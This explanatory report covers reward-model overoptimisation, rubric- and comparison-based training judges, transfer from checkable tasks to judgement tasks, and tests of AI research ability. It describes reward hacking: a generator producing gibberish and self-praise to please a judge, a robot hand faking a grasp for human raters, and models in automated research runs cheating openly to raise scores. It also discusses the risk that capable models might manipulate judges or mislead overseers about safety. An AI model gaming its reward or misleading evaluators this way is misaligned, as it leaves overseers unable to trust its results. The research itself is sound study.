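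The simplest way to use such a judge is *best-of-n sampling*, where the generator writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The other common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, changes the generator itself. In the usual version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A copy of the original generator supplies a penalty for drifting away from it. Training then maximises

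average score − c · KL

where c sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new generator's answers. For example, a generator that dropped half of its original output and kept the rest in the same proportions would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

In theory, the best generator under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/c) and rescales the results. With c = 0.5, raising an answer's score by one point makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. An initially very rare answer can therefore become common only if its score is very high or the penalty is weak.

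### Overoptimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful judge can lead a generator astray. A prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Share of original output | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, with a feature the judge overrates | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

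The judge ranks the two common answers correctly, so a test on ordinary output would make it look reliable. Best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

When the judge chooses from four answers, it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but among 100 the bad answer almost always appears at least once, and the judge scores it highest. The judge's score rises throughout, so the score alone doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

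Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" judge, in place of people. They trained smaller judges on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a generator against a smaller judge and checked the results with the gold one.

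For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original generator, then

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement over the original generator, and α and β depend on the judge. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β). The improvement falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β, and beyond that the output is worse than the original generator's.

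The divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of answers, n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, reached by choosing the best of about 147 answers. The improvement disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000.

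For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). This method moved the generator much further for the same change in score, so divergences can't be compared directly between the two methods. In these experiments, penalising drift had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

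Quality fell more slowly with larger judges, which had a smaller β. Judges trained on more comparisons also did better, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

### Why does quality fall instead of levelling off?

Random errors in a judge's scores would make optimisation less effective but would not reverse it. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, one point above average in true quality. The same ratio holds at every score, so choosing higher-scoring answers keeps raising quality on average.

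Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to using the judge outside its training distribution. The judge was trained on the original generator's answers, and longer answers might always have been better in that set. A judge that learned to reward length would then give its highest scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. Held-out comparisons from the original generator can't reveal this problem.

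This change of distribution is tied to the judge's errors, because an optimised generator moves towards whatever the judge scores too highly. Moving a wildlife camera to another forest also changes the distribution, but in a way unrelated to the classifier's errors. A judging mistake that affects one answer in a million hardly matters in an ordinary test, but it can dominate the generator's output after enough optimisation.

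Retraining the judge on the generator's new answers should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new judge for each, adds β · d · ln k to final quality. Because of the logarithm, going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining has diminishing gains, and that judges with more reasoning ability aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

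According to research cited in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), judges that started from the same pretrained model make correlated errors, so averaging several judges can't cancel those errors. The paper instead tests occasional checks by a gold-standard judge during training, and concludes that frequent checks curb overoptimisation.

### Later measurements

The same curve appears without a separate judge. Some methods train the generator directly on the human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

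Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold judge, which has 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n sampling reached. They also proved a limit on the improvement for a simplified model in which quality follows a bell curve:

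improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among the original answers, K is the divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of at most 6.4 nats, and ten times as many comparisons raise this to only 8.7 nats.

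In the experiments, the peak grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest judge, the predicted square root of ln M fitted only slightly better than ln M, with an R² of 0.992 against 0.990, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. Growth remained slow when the researchers added enough noise to the comparisons to change a third of the labels.

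In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning began to lose accuracy almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. A larger test compared the model's answers to 320 questions before and after the full 476 steps of training. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only four. They also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

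A learned judge can make very specific mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a judge that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An average can hide such a mistake. In *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual judges for robots, task success rose during training while one kind of failure became more common.

### Replacing the single score with a rubric

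A rubric breaks the judgement into questions that are easier to answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each training question, based on a reference answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked the trained model's answers against them. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

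reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Two essential criteria, with weights of 1.0, are to apply the right formula and to recommend a safe first dose. An important one, with a weight of 0.7, is to explain why the patient shouldn't get the full amount at once, and an optional one, with a weight of 0.3, is to point out how severe the condition is. Counting only these four, an answer without the explanation gets 2.3/3, or 0.77.

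In another version, GPT-4o-mini was given the rubric but returned one overall mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. Compared with training on overall marks given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and of 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% gain is smaller but more reliable evidence, because the science questions have correct answers.

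A smaller test on HealthBench compared several ways of using the same kind of expert knowledge:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

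Learning from judgements worked better than imitation here, even with the crudest judge. But a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Much of the benefit depends on a person or model being able to specify what a good answer to that question should contain, which is much harder for a short story than for a question about a dose of bicarbonate.

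### Replacing the score with comparisons

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained a judge that compares two pieces of writing. The judge writes principles suited to the task, then a critique, then a mark for each text. To train the generator, a program picks one of the generator's answers to a prompt at random, and the judge compares the other answers with it. Each of those answers earns +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers also trained the same base model against a conventional judge that gives each text a single score.

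| Training | WritingBench (public) | Alibaba's own test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Single-score judge | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained on single scores did best on WritingBench, a public benchmark, although many of its answers had degenerated into gibberish. It also added long passages explaining how well it had met the user's request, on average seven times as long as those of the model trained on comparisons. The benchmark evidently shared some of the judge's weaknesses.

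The single-score judge was nevertheless more accurate, agreeing with people's choices on 64.7% of held-out pairs of creative texts, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Accuracy on ordinary texts therefore doesn't show how well a judge will work as a reward, as in the example with three answers. However, the two models also differed in their training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Alibaba's own test also relies on another learned judge, although the company found that this judge's scores agreed well with people's.

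The human evidence is weaker. Jia and colleagues applied both methods to a second model, which had already learned from example answers. Evaluators preferred the pairwise version in 28 cases and the single-score version in 18, and judged the other 120 about equal. The ten-case difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about what an answer should be compared with. *Tournament Style RL* uses a fixed set of reference answers, ranked by quality beforehand, and each new answer's reward is the share of references it beats. The fixed set keeps the reward stable, and the paper reports better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks, results that people confirmed in blind comparisons. Jia and colleagues rejected fixed references because a generator's answers soon become better than the references. If every new answer beats every reference, all the rewards are the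 same.

Comparing a generator's answers with each other avoids this problem, because some always beat others. But the average win rate is then always 50%, so the reward can't show whether the answers are getting better. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which runs knockout rounds between a model's own long answers, relies on separate tests for this reason. Its tournaments scored 6.03 points higher than comparisons of every pair.

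Researchers can also use existing comparisons to train the generator as a judge. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, gave a model two answers from a preference dataset and rewarded it for picking the one the dataset marked as better, which a program can check. On seven open-ended benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.29 points higher on average than after training against a reward model. When the model trained only on these multiple-choice questions, its answers became far too short, so the researchers had to add a little reward-model training.

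### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a story generator on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. On average across several such criteria, performance on the trained criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half, so when the third is added, the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½.

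The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-4B, which compares the stories in pairs. Such a judge can be useful because a model can often recognise a better story than it usually writes. When Qwen3-4B picked the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 preferred that story to a single attempt more than half the time, and more often when there were more stories to choose from.

Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the fully trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the new model's stories 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric with ordinary marks. A fixed rubric with pairwise comparisons reached 69.6%, so most of that difference came from the comparisons. The changing criteria had a larger effect on medical conversations, where they accounted for nearly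 all of the gain over a fixed rubric.

Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new model's stories to the original model's 59.2% of the time, but when it scored stories against a rubric, the new model's average was slightly lower, at 40.0 compared with 40.8. The new model also lost to Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, in 72% of comparisons. So the method can raise a small model well above its starting point, and training keeps helping for over 1,000 steps, but there is no sign that the method removes the judge's limits.

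### What do generated faces suggest about human values?

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether AI systems could learn what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that human value is fragile. For example, if an AI system learned everything people value except variety, it might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant experience. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied with an analogy to faces. Nobody can write down what makes a face look right, yet networks learn it from examples without omitting essential features such as the nose. Grace suggested that they might learn human values equally well.

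Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace's post point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. One objection in the wider debate is that a face generator only has to produce typical faces, while an AI system that pursues a goal looks for whatever its learned model of that goal rates highest. The fair comparison would therefore be the image that a face-scoring network rates highest, which might not look like a face at all.

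Experiments with image generators support Grace's claim about learning. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, and the networks produced almost the same new faces, with noses. Networks do sometimes get the number of parts wrong. Kamb and Ganguli's produced trousers with three legs, but those networks had little information about distant parts of the picture. Nothing suggests that learning from examples tends to lose one essential feature and keep the rest.

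The objection also holds for search. When Yang and colleagues pushed Inception-based scores to an extreme, their generators produced unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. The model trained on Alibaba's single-score judge wrote gibberish. In both cases, the network behind the score had learned a lot about good images or good writing, but optimisation still found outputs that it scored too highly.

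Adversarial training complicates the objection, because it searches against a learned judge and produced convincing faces for years. It works because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output. People don't have to label the pictures, since the training program already records which ones are photographs. And once the generated faces match the real ones, the best discriminator gives every picture the same score, so the generator has no higher score to find. But with a judge of essays or conduct, people have to supply new labels as the generator changes, and the goal of doing better than the examples has no natural stopping point.

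So the dispute depends more on how hard another system will optimise against a network's learned values than on whether the network can learn them. Grace's analogy suits an assistant that imitates considerate people, since this is close to sampling faces. A planner that picks the highest-rated of billions of possible actions is closer to the far end of Gao and colleagues' curve. Today's chatbots lie in between, since developers start with imitation and then optimise. The curve rises before it falls, so moderate optimisation against an imperfect judge can improve a system, and larger judges trained on more data allow more optimisation before quality falls.

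Gao and colleagues caution that the curve may not hold for much more capable systems, because their models weren't able to manipulate the judge deliberately and more capable ones might be. Their experiments also treat the gold judge as the truth. With values, the truth has to come from people, who can be wrong about what they see. Anyone can see that a face has no nose, but the researchers mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to make it look as if it had grasped a ball, and the people rating it approved.

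## Does training on tasks with checkable answers improve tasks that need judgement?

A model trained to satisfy a learned judge can exploit the judge's errors. A program that compares an answer with the known solution to a maths problem leaves much less to exploit, so developers train language models heavily on checkable tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) attributes many of the recent gains in reasoning to this kind of training, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers would benefit if practising mathematics and programming also made a model better at writing, giving advice and choosing research projects.

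### How the training works

In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16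 attempts.

The method therefore needs many problems of suitable difficulty and a check that is practical to run on every attempt. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests provide both, but no program can mark an essay this way. Even in programming, the tests cover only part of what people want from code. The evaluation group METR found that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

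One way to measure how much this training helps elsewhere is to compare how many examples of each kind produce the same improvement. If 50,000 mathematics problems would improve a model's writing as much as 10,000 comparisons of essays, the exchange rate is five to one, and the mathematics might still be cheaper. In an online debate about this question, one guess for closely related tasks was between three and ten to one. The example was training a model on olympiad problems to improve its judgement of which of two proofs is clearer. If no number of mathematics problems would improve the model's essays, there is a barrier between the two kinds of task.

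### Transfer to other subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after training on tasks with checkable answers. They used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others, but results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the area they had trained on.

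The gains carried over to tasks that needed similar reasoning. Models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on programming, and those trained only on programming improved by 9.5 points on programming and 15.4 on mathematics. But across all the models trained on mathematics, programming or both, accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks fell by 0.3 points.

These models also differed in their starting points and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. The copies trained on mathematics and programming both improved at those two subjects but got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but also got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that open-ended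 reasoning includes the structured kind, so practising it helps with both. The last result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a model that had learned a broader kind of reasoning from knowledge questions should have improved at them.

They then repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, DAPO, and with a different starting model:

| Starting model and algorithm | Change on mathematics | Change on everything else |
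|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO | +4.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |

Each point gained on mathematics came with a change elsewhere of between a 0.6-point loss and a 0.2-point gain. The rate for law and medicine alone is probably lower, because "everything else" includes programming, which benefits from mathematics. The difference between the two columns also grew during training before levelling off.

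Some of the losses may have little to do with reasoning. A model trained on financial questions fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about a third, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format both before and after training. A more basic limitation is that the knowledge benchmarks also have answer keys. They test whether training carries over to less formal subjects, but none of them asks for an essay or advice.

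### The role of what the model already knows

Developers who want to train a model on judgement usually have few examples, unreliable labels and only a rough substitute for the true reward. Rahman and colleagues studied these three conditions in tasks with known answers, where they could measure the damage. In one experiment, they trained models on just eight mathematics problems. The table shows how many steps passed before the training reward levelled off, and how much the models had improved on other problems by then:

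| Model | Steps | Gain on mathematics | Gain on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Eight problems can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities that the Qwen models already had. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Llama reached full marks on the eight problems sooner than Qwen, but its steps often did not support its answers, which suggests that it was memorising them. Its attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. Llama also did worse on new problems when half or more of the training answers were wrong.

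Rahman and colleagues fixed this by first training a Llama model to imitate worked solutions that included the reasoning. The model then generalised under all three conditions. Training it to imitate only the final solutions did not work. Additional training on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked reasoning.

Experiments on causal reasoning gave similar results. Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on probability questions about diagrams of causes and effects. Some were about what an observation implies, such as how likely rain is if the lawn is wet. Others were about what an action would cause, or what would have happened if something had been different. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on kinds of question they hadn't been trained on than models trained to imitate example answers, but only for some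 combinations of model size and training question. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model was already fairly competent, in which case it improved the model's method and reduced its errors in intermediate calculations.

This suggests that practice on checkable problems could help with judgement tasks when a model already recognises good work but reasons carelessly about it. It would help little if the model had not learned, for example, what makes a research proposal good.

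### Three tests of research ability

Research includes both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. A program can measure whether an experiment improved a score, but people have to decide whether the experiment was worth doing. Three tests from 2026 covered different parts of research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August, describes using AI agents to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and used the score to choose the next. They worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours, while 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's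 *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model chooses experiments. The model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. It decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did all the programming. A model that reached a score with 20 hours of computing counted as twice as efficient as an expert who needed 40. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

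The third test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals. Their first opinions agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then let them discuss their disagreements, and kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Baig and colleagues estimated that another expert would make the same choice on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so on 60%. No other model, including the newer Claude Opus 5, clearly beat chance.

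The tests differ in what the AI system could learn while working and in how the researchers judged the result:

| Test | Feedback during the task | What decides the result | Conditions for the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A score for every method tried | Benchmark scores | One idea, with no chance to test it |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A score after each experiment | Score on hidden test data | Same computing budget and coding agent as the models |
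| Baig and colleagues | None | Researchers' opinions | Discussion and a chance to revise |

### Do the results conflict?

A system that can test many ideas has less need to judge them in advance. If one proposed method in 20 is excellent, someone who picks one at random without testing has a 5% chance of choosing an excellent one, while a system that tests 150 has a 99.95% chance of finding at least one. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and picking the best of so many noisy scores makes their result look somewhat better than it is. The human experts could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't regard the result as a direct comparison with people. *TASTE* allows no testing, so it measures the ability to judge ideas in advance, which the agents could largely do without.

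Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did get to test and revise their ideas, so the model's lead over them is better evidence of skill. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to score. In a further experiment, they hid the scores on four of the problems and did not tell the models how they would calculate the final result. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models. Still, the models built their own tests in almost every run, which suggests that they can do a good part of this work without a score.

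The transcripts also show a weakness in judgement that is not visible in the overall results. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human submissions.

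Chance explains some of the poor results on *TASTE*. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, and the pairs overlap because they involve only 50 proposals. Commenters on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the people could discuss their choices but the models could not, and that neither spent long enough on the proposals to form a considered opinion. One commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

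Changing the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated confidence by as much as 25 points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, but the sample was only 18 pairs. Following the prompt closely helps in most checkable tasks, so training on them may have strengthened this habit, but the experiment didn't test that.

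The labels in *TASTE* could also be wrong, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model that recognised an idea the researchers had underrated would lose points for it, whereas in Jaffe and Sherburn's test a higher score can show that a surprising choice of experiment was right. The two results are therefore compatible. Models are very good at research when results arrive quickly, but there is little evidence so far that they can predict which proposals experts would choose.

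None of the three tests shows what caused these abilities. The companies train their models on a mixture of text, human preferences and checkable problems. Hu and colleagues removed one part of the training for small models to see what changed, but outsiders can't do that with the companies' models.

### Is there a barrier?

The strongest evidence for a barrier is that in some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on tasks with checkable answers made models worse at tasks that need judgement. Weak transfer would only make training expensive, but if more mathematics makes a model worse at legal questions, no amount of it will help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar split in GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He says the model can solve extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly,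 but is poor at working out what the user wanted. This is his summary of users' impressions, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Optimising a score can also lead away from its purpose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that models often misunderstood the spirit of a task and sometimes cheated openly to raise the score. In a milder case, Chen and colleagues' methods had to preserve a model's general abilities, but the check could only detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

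*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research done by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive them. Some research questions, such as whether a future AI system will be safe, are so hard to supervise that people overlook errors in the answers. Agents trained on human judgements would then make errors that their trainers can't see. Collecting more of their work may not help, because agents with the same parameters and training data tend to make the same mistakes. This argument would apply even if skills carried over well from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that need judgement.

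The opposing view is that judgement is an ordinary skill for which models have had little training data. *Research is exploration* argues that research taste comes from experience of many experiments, direct or second-hand, and that it loses value as a field moves on to new questions. On this view, models lack taste because, like new students, they have little of this experience.

The labels in *TASTE* show how scarce such data are. Four researchers assessed each of 45 groups of proposals, each spending two and a half hours on every five groups, including discussion. That is 90 hours of expert work for 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair. Hu and colleagues trained each of their models on 40,000 problems. At the same rate, labelling 40,000 pairs would take one full-time expert about 20 years. Models may therefore be bad at this task partly because nobody has yet paid to train them on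 it.

A task can also look untrainable only because current models are so far from doing it. In one test, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a published experiment in which two AI systems debate each other, and each attempt was scored on 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. If a program had marked the early attempts only as right or wrong, nearly all would have received the same reward, and GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. Performance on freelance jobs has risen similarly. A year ago, the best agent completed 2.5% of one set of jobs acceptably, and IT Brew reports that top models now complete about a fifth.

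If the main problem is a shortage of data, training directly on judgement should work better than waiting for skills to carry over from mathematics. The gains from rubrics and comparisons of stories support this. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it also trained Astra directly to produce clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents, and that the writing now has less filler.

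Direct training still depends on the quality of the verdicts. About 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed arose because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. More opinions can't settle those cases, but experiments sometimes can, which would turn part of the judgement into a checkable task. Bowkis and colleagues' objection is hardest to answer for research about systems that don't exist yet, because there is no experiment to run.
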